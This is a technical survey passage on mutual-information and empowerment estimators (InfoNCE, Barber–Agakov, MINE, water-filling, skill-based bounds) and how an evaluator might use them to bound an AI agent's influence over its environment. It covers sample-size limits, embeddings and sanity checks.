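Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found no method that was best in all their tests. They argue that any estimator that makes no assumptions needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the mutual information. Their example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal bins and reports which bin a random number falls in. The mutual information is log n, and seeing every bin takes at least n samples. The example illustrates the claim more than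 proves it. They draw from it a ceiling of log N for N samples, which is about half that of McAllester and Stratos. N samples can't show more than N values, but if none repeat, that is evidence that there are many more.

Assumptions about smoothness reduce the required sample size more. Foresti and colleagues analyse MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. If the functions it must learn have a fixed degree of smoothness, the required sample size grows linearly with the number of dimensions and more slowly than linearly with the total information. But those functions become exponentially steeper as the information per dimension grows. In a 64-dimensional test with a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 nats for Gaussian variables and only 50 for uniform variables with the same dependence.

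Rounding can also limit an estimate, even when the right formula is known. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats of information. An error of one millionth in the correlation, roughly the precision of ordinary single-precision arithmetic, changes that result by about half a nat. Assumptions of smoothness are even less suited to commands, since changing one character can turn a working command into an error message.

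*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) instead changes the quantity being estimated, replacing the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. This avoids rewarding a network for exaggerating one tiny difference between outcomes, but the result depends on how the researcher measures distance between observations. The result is also not in bits, so it can't serve as an estimate of empowerment.

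### Known action probabilities

An evaluator of an AI agent often knows the probability of each action, although the theorem does not assume this knowledge. The evaluator can calculate these probabilities from the model's token probabilities or, if the environment can be reset, choose the actions at random with known probabilities.

The Barber–Agakov bound subtracts the decoder's average loss from the entropy of the actions. The evaluator can calculate the entropy, so they only need to estimate the loss from samples, which is an ordinary average with no exponential.

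In the example of the 1,000-digit string, a decoder could give a probability of 99 per cent to the string on the screen and spread the rest evenly over all possible strings. Its largest possible loss is then about 1,007 bits. If the screen matches in all 10,000 runs, the sampling-error formula deducts about 16 bits, so the evaluator can certify 984 bits with 99 per cent confidence. The theorem allowed only 34 bits because the strings might have come from a short list, but the known probabilities rule that out.

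They exclude it only if the draws are truly random. If a program's only source of randomness is a 32-bit seed, it can produce at most 2³² different strings from a fixed prompt, so the true information is at most 32 bits.

Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, show how much such knowledge is worth. They measured the information between the random code fed into an image generator and the image that came out. The code corresponds to an agent's action and the image to its observation. The table gives results in nats for two generators of handwritten digits, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN):

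| What the method knows | Method | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | InfoNCE, 1,000 candidates | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Probabilities of the codes | Barber–Agakov | 37.9 | 21.4 |
| Probabilities of the codes | GIWAE, 1,000 candidates | 43.8 | 27.2 |
| Probabilities of the codes | MINE-AIS | 57.7 | 40.8 |
| Probabilities of codes, and of images given codes | Annealed importance sampling | 65.1 to 65.2 | 53.4 to 53.5 |

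GIWAE combines a decoder with a critic. It samples the wrong candidates from the decoder, so the critic has to distinguish the true code from plausible alternatives. The critic can raise the decoder's estimate by at most log K, whereas InfoNCE's entire estimate cannot exceed log K.

MINE-AIS trains its critic against codes that a random search produces, then evaluates the bound by annealed importance sampling. Annealed importance sampling moves through a series of intermediate distributions, from one that is easy to sample towards the target. Under idealised sampling, the gap between its upper and lower limits shrinks in proportion to the number of intermediate steps. The MINE-AIS value is not guaranteed in general to be a lower bound, because part of the procedure starts from an approximate distribution. The searches also use continuous codes, so text actions would need a different search.

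Known probabilities don't help a method that still compares against random samples. MINE and NWJ compare the outcome of an action with outcomes from the marginal distribution p(o|s), the mixture of outcomes over everything the agent might do in that state. The evaluator can sample from this mixture by resetting the environment, but calculating the probability of a particular outcome requires summing over every possible action. The divergence form of the theorem covers this case, where one distribution may be known completely but the other is available only through samples. In the string example, 10,000 shuffled pairs limit such a method to 13 bits.

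The proof of this limit covers only methods whose guarantee holds for any two distributions, such as Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ, because the mixture q′ it uses is generally not a distribution of independent actions and outcomes. A method that uses the known action probabilities in its formula, such as Barber–Agakov, can avoid the limit. McAllester and Stratos themselves call the setting awkward, since anyone who knew the distribution of true pairs completely could in principle calculate the rest.

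Brekelmans and colleagues give an extreme example with a generator of colour photographs. Annealed importance sampling placed the information between about 480 and 488 nats. A contrastive bound gave only 13.82 nats, which is ln 1,000,000, even though it used the exact probability of each image given each code and a million randomly drawn comparison codes. The same ceiling applies over whole episodes. Ivanova and colleagues describe a contrastive bound for a series of experiments that uses the exact likelihood of the complete history, but with L alternatives it can't exceed log(L + 1).

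### Lower and upper bounds as safety evidence

A valid lower bound shows that an agent has at least a certain amount of influence. If a laboratory requires a review of any agent with more than 20 bits, a lower bound of 25 bits is enough to trigger one. A lower bound of 5 bits doesn't justify skipping the review, because a poor decoder or a small sample can produce a low bound even when the agent's influence is large. For instance, if the screen showed the agent's string encrypted with a fixed key, the information would still be 1,000 bits, but a decoder that couldn't break the cipher would find almost none.

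Estimates of potential empowerment can also be too low because some actions were never tried. Suppose an agent's ordinary commands lead to four distinguishable results, but one long password opens an account from which it could produce 2⁵⁰ more. Over a horizon long enough to use the account, its potential empowerment is about 50 bits. A million random commands would almost certainly miss the password, and the estimate would be 2 bits. A claim that the agent can't exceed some level therefore needs an upper bound.

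The simplest upper bound is the horizon times the logarithm of the number of actions:

E ≤ n log |A|

The base-2 logarithm of the number of possible action sequences is an upper limit on the capacity in bits. Calculating it needs no samples, and it holds for both open-loop and closed-loop agents. It also covers effects that the evaluator can't observe. For free text, the limit is too loose to be useful. For example, it is 3,322 bits for a 200-token command from a vocabulary of 100,000.

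The Blahut–Arimoto upper bound, the largest divergence of any action's outcomes from the average, can be much tighter. Häger and Agrell (2022), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Capacity Upper Bounds*, use the fact that any other reference distribution q(o) in place of the average also gives a valid limit:

C ≤ max D(p(o|a) ‖ q(o)), over all actions a

In the lever example, a reference distribution in which the light is on half the time gives an upper limit of 1 bit, and one in which it is on a fifth of the time gives the exact capacity, 0.322 bits. Häger and Agrell train one network to improve the reference distribution and another to estimate the divergences from samples. On three types of noisy communication channel, their estimates came close to the capacity or to the best available lower bounds.

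However, they warn that the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. They estimate each divergence with a formula like MINE's, which can give values that are too low, and the largest of several underestimates may fall below the capacity. For continuous inputs, they also check only a grid of values, with 15 values in two of the tests. A grid is reasonable for a signal whose effects change smoothly with its strength, but a grid of commands would not reliably include the password.

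An evaluator who can calculate p(o|a) doesn't need a critic to compute the divergences. This could be possible when another language model plays a user or a tool, because its token probabilities give the probability of each reply. The average divergence over the agent's own actions is then an upper bound on effective empowerment, and the evaluator can estimate it by sampling. An upper bound on potential empowerment still requires the maximum divergence over all actions.

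Poole and colleagues give a version that needs no trained reference. For each outcome, it uses the average of p(o|a) over the other actions in the batch as the reference probability. They found large bias and variance when the batch was too small. With the 1,024 buttons and a batch of 64, about 94 per cent of outcomes could not have come from any other action in the batch, so the reference probability is 0 and the bound is infinite.

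Known action probabilities also give an upper bound on effective empowerment when the environment is a black box. The mutual information between actions and observations can't exceed the entropy of the actions. Subtracting the part that runs from observations to actions leaves:

I(A(1:n) → O(1:n)) ≤ Σ H(Aᵢ | A(1:i−1), O(1:i−1)), for i = 1 to n

The right-hand side is the total uncertainty about the agent's next action at each step. The evaluator can estimate it from the token probabilities in recorded episodes. If the 200-token command had an average entropy of half a bit per token, it could contribute at most 100 bits, far below the simplest limit of 3,322 bits. If the model reasons privately first, including that reasoning in the entropy loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

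However, a low value of this bound is poor evidence of safety. It applies only to the prompt and sampling settings tested, and it is 0 for an agent that is certain to delete every file. To be reassured about what an agent could do, the evaluator needs an upper limit on its potential empowerment, and can get one by restricting its actions instead of collecting more data. An agent that may issue only ten commands, each from a list of 20 with no free text, has a potential empowerment of at most 10 log₂ 20, or about 43 bits, however the environment responds.

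## High-dimensional observations and the choice of representation

An agent that loads the same web page twice rarely receives identical text, because the page may contain a clock, a session number or a new advertisement. A program that counts outcomes treats every new string as a new state of the world. If no string repeats in the log, each one is paired with only one command, so the pages appear to reveal the commands that came before them even if the commands have no effect. A longer log hardly helps, because there are too many possible observations. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷.

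### Many dimensions and much information

Learned estimators avoid counting, but large observations cause them two separate difficulties: the number of dimensions (separate values, such as pixels or tokens) and the amount of information to measure. A photograph of a room has millions of pixels but may carry only 1 bit about whether the agent flipped the light switch. If the agent types a random whole number below a trillion, that single value carries about 40 bits.

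When observations have many dimensions but carry little information about the actions, the critic must find the few values that matter. With too few samples, it misses them or fits chance patterns. Collecting more runs or discarding irrelevant pixels can fix this. When observations carry a lot of information about the actions, InfoNCE still hits its ceiling and NWJ and MINE still give erratic results, even if the evaluator knows which values matter.

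Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested the effects of high dimension and high mutual information separately. They drew ten pairs of correlated numbers and passed each side through its own fixed random network, which turned the ten numbers into 500. When the two sides shared 4 bits, the estimators InfoNCE and SMILE were both accurate with a few hundred samples, fewer than the number of dimensions. At 8 bits, with the dimensions unchanged, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of its batch size of 128. SMILE's estimates were far too high and got worse with more data.

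### A protocol for dependence with few latent dimensions

In that test, ten underlying variables linked the two sides, a number called the latent dimension. Abdelaleem and colleagues then spread the same 4 bits over more latent variables. With 100, the estimators recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 the estimates stayed far below 4 bits. For a simplified Gaussian model, they derive that the number of samples needed to detect any dependence grows roughly as K²/I, where K is the latent dimension and I is the total information. For the same total information, ten times as many latent variables therefore require about a hundred times as many samples for detection, and accurate estimation requires more samples than detection.

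When an agent picks from a menu of four commands, its observations probably depend on its actions in this simple way, even if the resulting pages are long. The dependence isn't simple when an agent writes free text and later reads it back, because every word can vary separately.

The protocol of Abdelaleem and colleagues has five main steps:

1. Start with InfoNCE and a separable critic, suited to the type of data. If the estimate approaches the logarithm of the batch size, or SMILE gives a very different value, increase the batch size or switch to SMILE with the probabilistic encoders described below.
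2. For each γ from 1 to 10, split the data at random into γ equal parts without overlap, and train a critic on each part.
3. During training, track the estimate on held-out data. Find the training pass at which it peaks, and record the estimate on the training data from that pass.
4. Repeat with longer encodings until the estimate stops rising.
5. Plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend the line to γ = 0 and report the value there with a prediction interval. Otherwise, report that the estimate is unreliable.

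Each part contains N/γ of the N samples, so γ = 0 corresponds to unlimited data. The extrapolation removes a bias that is inversely proportional to the number of samples. To check for linearity, the researchers fit the curve a₂γ² + a₁γ + a₀ and require |a₂/a₁| to be at most 0.1. If the ratio is higher, they drop the smallest parts and try again, and they give up once only values of γ up to 5 remain.

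Step 3 breaks the usual rule of computing the final estimate on held-out data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value is too low on average, but they prove only that it is lower than the training value. Their support for trusting the training value is that their estimates never significantly exceeded the truth in experiments. The reported number is therefore not a certified lower bound, and an evaluator who needs one should also give the held-out InfoNCE value.

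The evaluator should also put each episode of an agent's logs entirely in either the training or the held-out data. Consecutive steps of an episode resemble each other, so splitting the steps at random would put near-copies in both.

The probabilistic encoders address memorisation. An ordinary encoder turns each observation into a point, and with few samples it can give every observation its own distinctive point. A probabilistic encoder produces a mean and a variance and draws a random code from that bell curve. Training minimises:

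L = R(A) + R(O) − β I(Z_A; Z_O)

Z_A and Z_O are the random codes for the action and the observation, and the last term contains the estimated information between them. R(A) and R(O) penalise codes whose distribution differs from a standard normal distribution. The experiments used β = 512, so the penalties are mild. In the 8-bit test, SMILE with these encoders stayed close to the true value with more than about 100 samples.

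The full protocol gave these results, in bits:

| Data | Samples | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks, 500 dimensions per side | 256 | 4 | 4.1 ± 0.2 |
| Random networks, 500 dimensions per side | 16,384 | 4 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| Noisy handwritten digits, 784 pixels per side | 16,384 | 3.32 | 3.13 ± 0.12 |

The second estimate used 64 times as much data as the first, but it is still below the true value by three times its stated margin, which includes scatter but not systematic error. In the digit test, each pair consisted of two different images of the same digit, so the images shared only the digit's identity. The estimates were reliable only with several thousand samples, which Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute to the digits forming separate clusters. Files and web pages also change between distinct states, so they may resemble the digits more than the smooth synthetic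 data.

The straightness test can also miss a bad critic. On a standard benchmark with spiral-shaped data and a true value of 1.02 nats, the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, yet the plot passed the straightness test. Widening the critic's hidden layers from 16 units to 256 raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05 nats.

### No estimator wins everywhere

The 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators of three types. Variational estimators are critic-based bounds such as MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE. Generative estimators, here two versions of MINDE, model the data itself. Nearest-neighbour estimators, here KSG and WKL, use the distances between samples to estimate how densely the data cluster, without training a network. The tasks included continuous and discrete distributions with known formulas, simple data that a trained network had transformed into complicated shapes, and pairs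 of real images.

With one Gaussian number on each side and a true value of 2 nats, both nearest-neighbour methods gave 2.00. The table shows average estimates for harder Gaussian cases, in nats:

| Estimator | 4 dimensions, 1,000 samples, true value 8 | 4 dimensions, 100,000 samples, true value 8 | 64 dimensions, 100,000 samples, true value 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
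| MINE | 6.71 | 6.66 | 9.51 |
| KSG | 5.16 | 7.38 | 4.95 |
| WKL | 8.62 | 8.23 | 60.73 |
| MINDE-C | 28.90 | 7.81 | 99.58 |

MINDE-C came closest in the last column, but with 1,000 samples its estimate was more than three times the true value. WKL's average in the last column looks reasonable, but its standard deviation across runs was about 24 nats. Information increases by 2 nats per dimension in this series, so we can't tell from the last column whether the other methods failed because of the number of dimensions or the amount of information.

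Foresti and colleagues tested the estimators on images only at low levels of mutual information. They paired handwritten digits by class, up to a true value of 2.3 nats, and gave the estimators the raw pixels. At 2.3 nats, MINE was wrong by 0.40 nats, MINDE-C by 0.51 and NWJ by 1.36, while InfoNCE and the nearest-neighbour methods ran out of time. On raw colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the variational estimators failed completely. The researchers then used an image-recognition network to reduce each photograph to an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises it. With 16 numbers per photograph, KSG, MINE and InfoNCE were all within about 0.01 nats at the same true value. With 512 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE were still within 0.03, but KSG ran out of time and MINDE became unstable. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators,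 which should in theory learn the compression themselves.

This test favours compression, because the photographs in each pair shared only their class, and image-recognition networks are good at telling classes apart. Someone evaluating an agent rarely knows in advance which differences the embedding must keep.

Later work has not produced a clear best estimator either. *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (Holmsen, Øksnes et al., 2026) introduces VINE, which breaks a complicated dependence into many dependences between pairs of variables. The paper compares VINE with three neural estimators on synthetic images of blurred spots, compressed to 12 numbers, and of rectangles, compressed to 40. When the true mutual information was 7 nats, VINE gave 6.3 for the spots and 7.9 for the rectangles, MINE gave 5.8 and 5.7, and VCE gave 7.02 and 3.7. When it was 1 nat, VCE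 gave only 0.03 for the spots and 0.10 for the rectangles.

These methods work on continuous numbers, so text needs an embedding first. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) avoids this step with INFO-SEDD, which works on tokens directly. It hides tokens at random and trains a network to predict which tokens could fill the gaps. When one variable is completely hidden, the same network models the other variable alone, so a single model supplies both the joint and the marginal distributions. On synthetic sequences with a true mutual information of 50 nats, INFO-SEDD estimated 47.8 from 100,000 samples, compared with 32.6 for MINDE, 19.0 for SMILE and 7.2 for MINE. The method is promising for logs of commands and text, but its error guarantee depends on how well the network has learned the distribution.

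### What an embedding can lose

The data-processing inequality limits what any such compression can do. If e is a fixed function of the observation O, then:

I(A; e(O)) ≤ I(A; O)

The two sides are equal if O can be recovered from e(O). Two observations with the same embedding count as one outcome, so an effect that doesn't change the embedding adds nothing to the score. The choice of embedding therefore determines which effects count as influence.

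The inequality applies to the true values, so an estimate may well rise after compression, as it did for the photographs, because the estimator misses less of the remaining information. A valid lower bound computed from embeddings is also a valid lower bound for the full observations, but an upper bound computed from embeddings may not be an upper bound for the full observations. Abdelaleem and colleagues ran noisy CIFAR photographs through a fixed, previously trained network, and the estimates settled near 3 bits for ten classes and 4 bits for 100 classes. They treat these values as an empirical upper limit on the information the photographs share. But the inequality implies that the photographs share at least as much information as the network's outputs do, and they may share more, since the fixed network may have discarded some of it.

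Two mistakes can push a score above the true influence. The first is to let the encoder see the agent's actions. If a language model summarises each page after reading the agent's command, the summary may repeat the command, so the encoder must see only the observation. The second is to compress the starting state too far. In the earlier example of the two locked rooms, an agent that only types the name of its room would score 1 bit instead of 0 if the encoding of the starting state omitted the room.

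Sometimes the evaluator wants to exclude a real but trivial effect. For example, a command line prints back whatever the agent types, so the capacity measured from a full transcript includes all the variety in the agent's commands, even if every command fails. Deleting the echoed text leaves only the results.

### One character and a page of advertisements

Suppose one digit in a file of 10,000 binary digits controls whether the agent may delete other users' data. If the agent sets that digit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, its influence is 1 bit, because anyone who reads the digit knows which value the agent chose.

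Suppose the embedding is the share of 1s in the file. If the other digits are the same in every run, the share might be 0.5000 after one action and 0.5001 after the other. The exact share preserves the full bit, but rounding it to three decimal places reduces the influence to 0. If the other 9,999 digits vary at random, the share fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.005, fifty times the effect of the decisive digit, and the information falls to about 0.00007 bits. Text embeddings are far more elaborate than this average, but they also compress a long file into a fixed number of values, and their training may not have rewarded preserving one particular character.

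A better representation here is a list of the changes since the previous version of the file. The previous version and the list together determine the new file, so no information is lost as long as the calculation conditions on the previous version. The decisive character then makes up the whole observation instead of one part in 10,000.

Advertisements cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent puts one of two products in a shopping basket, and the page shows the basket among dozens of advertisements that the site picks at random. The true influence is again 1 bit. Independent advertisements don't reduce it, but they make it harder to detect. A critic with few samples can memorise which advertisements happened to appear with which product. Principal component analysis, a common compression method that Holmsen and colleagues used on their images, keeps the directions in which the data vary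 most. On this page the advertisements vary most, so the method could discard the basket and leave 0 bits.

Cropping the page to the basket restores the signal, much as Ji and colleagues counted only the inventory in Crafter. But if the site picks advertisements according to what the agent has viewed, the agent influences them too, and cropping leaves that influence out of the measurement. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation and can't be determined from the formula for empowerment.

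### Checks an evaluator can run

If the evaluator shuffles the actions between runs to break their link to outcomes, the estimate should fall to about 0. The whole procedure, including training the critic, has to be rerun on the shuffled data, or the check won't reveal memorisation. Actions must also be shuffled only between runs that share a starting state. Where each state occurs only once, the evaluator can instead sample a new action from the language model with the same prompt and pair it with the recorded outcome. If actions had no effect on outcomes, the probability that the real estimate would exceed those from all of 19 such reshuffled logs would be at most 1 in 20.

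On the 16-number photograph embeddings, WKL was exactly right when the true value was 0, but an estimator that always returns 0 would also pass that test. At every other level, WKL's error equalled the true value, as that estimator's would.

The evaluator also needs test cases where the correct answer is known and greater than zero. One could easily adapt the class-pairing method of Foresti and colleagues by sorting real web pages into 16 folders without overlap and letting each of 16 actions open a random page from its own folder. If the actions are equally likely, the information between action and page is exactly 4 bits. The target for InfoNCE is slightly lower, about 3.8 bits with 64 candidates, because of the shortfall that Ryu and colleagues identified. The evaluator should also include faint signals, such as a single changed character, since a method that detects conspicuous differences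 may still miss subtle ones.

Partial shuffling tests the scale of an estimate when the true value is unknown. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi paired each machine-written summary with its own news article with probability ρ, and with a random article otherwise. The information should then be ρ times its original value, minus at most 1 bit for the uncertainty about which pairs are genuine. INFO-SEDD's estimates came closest to this prediction, while the rival methods gave values that were much too low or erratic. The 1-bit allowance makes the test weak for an agent whose total influence is only 1 or 2 bits.

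**Stability.** The estimate should change little with the random seed or the amount of data. But estimates that agree across seeds can still be wrong. InfoNCE gave 6.24 nats in all ten runs of a test with a true value of 64, because every run hit the same ceiling.

Different encoders may legitimately give different scores, since each preserves different information. If the scores are valid lower bounds, the highest is the most informative, but the evaluator should choose the encoder on one part of the data and compute the score on another, to avoid choosing an encoder whose score is high by chance. The best estimator may also change with the encoder. In tests on film reviews in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025), VCE recovered 96 per cent of the information from embeddings by the language model Llama 3, and MINE 87 per cent. With embeddings by BERT, an older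 model, MINE recovered 95 per cent and VCE 81 per cent. The true values also differed between the two tests, so the encoder may not be the only cause.

Another check is to reword observations without changing their meaning, as Song and colleagues did with text games. Encoders can also agree because they all ignore the same detail. For the file with the decisive digit, an evaluator would learn more by changing that digit by hand and checking whether each embedding changes.

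## Searching for the behaviour that reaches capacity

An estimator of mutual information scores one way of behaving. Potential empowerment is the highest score that any behaviour could achieve, so measuring it also requires a search for that behaviour. The shortfall of an estimate then has two parts:

capacity − estimate = (capacity − information under the behaviour found) + (information under that behaviour − estimate)

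A better estimator reduces only the second part. In the example with 1,024 buttons, suppose the search finds only behaviours that press the same eight buttons. A perfect estimator then gives 3 bits instead of 10. It would also give 3 bits for an agent that can reach only eight buttons, so we can't tell from the score whether the search was poor or the agent is weak. Blahut–Arimoto avoids this problem because it has a complete table and is guaranteed to reach the global maximum, but a neural search has neither the table nor the guarantee.

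### Learning a decoder and an action source together

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the two alternating updates of Blahut–Arimoto with neural networks. One network is a Barber–Agakov decoder q(a|s,o), where a is now a whole sequence of actions. The other is a source, which proposes such sequences. Training repeats three steps:

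1. The agent acts, and the program records the starting state, the actions and the final state.
2. The decoder learns from these records to identify the actions.
3. With the decoder fixed, the source shifts towards sequences that the decoder identifies reliably.

The third step has an exact solution. Each sequence gets a weight e^u, where u is the average of log q(a|s,o) over the outcomes that may follow it. Dividing the weights by their total Z gives the best source for that decoder, and log Z is the estimate of empowerment. For the four buttons and a perfect decoder, each weight is 1, so Z is 4 and the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

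When there are too many action sequences to list, the weights can't be summed directly. Mohamed and Rezende instead train a source network h(a|s), whose probabilities sum to 1, and a second network ψ(s), which gives one number per state. They fit log h(a|s) + ψ(s) to log q(a|s,o) by least squares. If the fit is exact, ψ(s) equals log Z. The fit can err in either direction, so ψ(s) isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the capacity, although log Z is.

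The alternation can also get stuck. Suppose the decoder recognises the first three buttons but gives the fourth a probability of only 0.001 when its light comes on. The source then presses the fourth button about once in 3,000 presses. A batch of 1,000 presses has a 72 per cent chance of not including it, and the decoder can't learn to recognise the button from such a batch. Until it does, the estimate stays at 1.58 bits, the same as if the fourth button did nothing.

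When actions are continuous, the source can also spread out without limit. To prevent this, Mohamed and Rezende constrain its entropy, which changes the estimate to (1/β) log Z, with weights e^(βu). This estimates capacity only when β is 1. At β = 2, for example, the four buttons would score 1 bit instead of 2.

The tests used simulated rooms with at most 400 states, where Blahut–Arimoto could compute exact values. The agent had five actions and a five-step horizon, and the networks received only 20-by-20-pixel images. In two connected rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. A straight-line fit with a correlation of 1.00 would also have an R² of about 1, so the 0.90 presumably measures direct agreement with the exact values. The method therefore ranked locations almost perfectly but was somewhat off in level or scale. The ranking is enough for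 an agent choosing where to go, but an evaluator who applies a threshold in bits also needs the level to be accurate.

Their appendix suggests a partial check on the search. When each action has only one possible result, the behaviour that reaches capacity leads to every attainable end state equally often. On the open grid, two random steps return the agent to its starting cell five times in 25, but reach each cell two steps away in a straight line only once in 25. This unevenness lowers the score from 3.70 bits to 3.54. An evaluator can look for similar unevenness in the recorded end states, but the check can't reveal states the search never reached.

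### Fitting a channel whose capacity has a formula

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, avoid training a source by fitting a type of channel whose capacity engineers can already calculate. In a linear Gaussian channel, a matrix G(s) turns the actions into an outcome, and bell-curve noise is added:

O = G(s) A + noise

The matrix can be split into independent directions. Each has a gain gᵢ, which compares the effect of an action in that direction with the noise. If the average squared size of the actions, called their power, can't exceed P, the capacity is:

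C = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢ pᵢ), over all ways of dividing P into shares pᵢ

The best division of power, called water-filling, starts with the strongest direction and adds weaker ones as the budget grows. With gains of 4 and 1 and a budget of 1, the best shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the capacity is 1.17 bits. Raising the budget to 10 raises the capacity to 3.49 bits, so the score depends on how much power the evaluator allows.

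Few environments are linear, so the Latent-GCE method trains encoders to turn observations and action sequences into codes, and another network to produce a matrix for each starting code. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the observations and action sequences from their codes, and errors in predicting the final code from the matrix and the actions.

This replaces the search error with a modelling error. Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but at best it is unbiased for the capacity of the fitted Gaussian channel, which may differ from that of the environment. The score also depends on the arbitrary scale of the codes to which the power limit and assumed noise apply. If an encoder doubled every observation code and the decoder halved it, the gains would quadruple and the score would rise, even though the environment had not changed.

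The experiments therefore compare the shape of the results instead of the number of bits. All the methods tested found that a ball in a box has the most control at the centre. Only one of three methods, Latent-GCE, consistently balanced a pendulum upright, where the pendulum's empowerment is highest. Zhao and colleagues also balanced the pendulum from 64-by-64-pixel images and kept a simulated hopping robot standing with a horizon of 64 steps.

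In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) use the same capacity formula without learned codes. They calculate how small actions would change the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. They then assume Gaussian actions, add sensor noise and apply water-filling. When several agents share an environment, the method treats the others' actions as additional noise. For example, an agent with a gain, power and noise variance of 1 has a capacity of 0.5 bits, which falls to 0.16 bits if the others' actions raise the noise variance to 4. An agent's score can therefore depend on what the evaluator assumes about the other agents.

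Approximating with small changes works for a pendulum, where doubling a gentle push roughly doubles its effect. It works less well for commands, and would miss the earlier example of a password that opens an account, because entering the password is not a small change from doing nothing.

### Shaping the input to an unknown channel

Communications engineers have a similar problem when they can send signals through a channel but have no description of it. In *Capacity of Continuous Channels with Memory via Directed Information Neural Estimator*, Aharoni, Tsur and colleagues (2020) alternate between training an estimator and training an input generator. The generator turns random numbers into signals. When there is feedback, it also receives the channel's earlier outputs.

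The estimator uses two networks, each of which applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula to measure how far the next output departs from a uniformly random value. It compares against uniform values rather than shuffled outputs because shuffling would destroy the order of events. The first network receives only the earlier outputs, while the second also receives the inputs. Subtracting the first result from the second gives the estimate of directed information per step. This estimate is not a bound, because it is the difference between two lower bounds.

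In each round, the program sends generated signals through the channel and trains the estimator on the recorded outputs. It then freezes the estimator and adjusts the generator to raise the estimate. When training ends, it computes the final estimate from about a million samples.

Aharoni and colleagues tested this on a channel where part of each step's noise carries over to the next. Their estimates closely matched the known exact capacity, both with and without feedback. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* reports similar agreement for signals with four values per step. These checks are stronger evidence than a balanced pendulum because they compare amounts of information instead of rankings. But the signals were small and had smooth effects, unlike computer commands.

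The same paper proves that the estimate converges to the maximum for a broad class of inputs as data accumulate. However, the theorem defines the estimate as the best value that any generator network could achieve, so it assumes that training will find the best generator rather than proving it.

Training this generator requires gradients, which discrete symbols don't allow. Tsur and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. The policy chooses the next symbol from the history of inputs and outputs, and its reward is the estimated information that the symbol conveys through the next output. On every channel tested, the estimate either reached the known capacity or fell between known bounds. This method is closer to an agent that emits tokens, and it also needs only samples from the channel.

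All three papers estimate a long-run average per step, so one-time effects disappear. The agent in front of eight one-way doors has 3 bits of empowerment, but averaged over n steps this is 3/n bits per step, which approaches 0 as n grows. The effect of an irreversible act such as deleting a backup would disappear in the same way, so an evaluator interested in such acts needs a finite or discounted horizon.

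### Skills as a lower bound on empowerment

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues search over sets of skills instead of sequences of actions. In their method, SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), each skill is a policy with its own label z, drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere. As before, the information that later states carry about the skill is a lower bound on the starting state's potential empowerment.

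Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that drawing the labels uniformly doesn't lower the attainable maximum, because the policy can assign any share of the sphere to the same behaviour. In the lever and light example, the channel reached capacity when the agent pulled the lever 40 per cent of the time, and a skill policy can reproduce this by pulling it for 40 per cent of the labels.

SEE trains a skill policy to make each skill recognisable from its results, and a potential policy to move the agent to states from which the skills are most recognisable. In each training episode, the potential policy acts for 100 steps, then the program draws a skill and the skill policy takes over. This concentrates training on the states that the potential policy reaches, because learning skills for every possible starting state would be impractical.

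A classifier trained with InfoNCE looks at a starting state s₀ and a later state s₊ and picks out the true skill from a batch of candidates. It scores each candidate as:

f = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

The network φ encodes a state as a list of numbers. Each skill z gets a score, which is high when the change from φ(s₀) to φ(s₊) points in the direction of z. Normalising the scores gives q(z|s₀,s₊), the estimated probability that the agent was using skill z.

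At each step, the skill policy's reward is log [q(z|s₀,s′)/p(z)], where s′ is the state just reached. Its value function V is the expected sum of these rewards, discounted by γ per step and multiplied by 1 − γ. This leads to the chain of inequalities behind the method:

average of V(s₀) over skills ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

The discount weights are the probabilities of the random stopping times introduced earlier, so the average of V is the Barber–Agakov bound with a skill in place of an action. The second inequality holds by definition.

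Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four exits and has one skill for each. Nothing shows which skill it is using until it leaves on the fifth step. From then on, the classifier always identifies the skill correctly and each reward is 2 bits. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31 bits. At a spot where every exit is one step away, the value is 2 bits, so the potential policy learns to walk there. In practice, the program averages V over eight random skills and uses the result as the potential policy's reward.

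### Crafter, AntSoccer and BuilderBench

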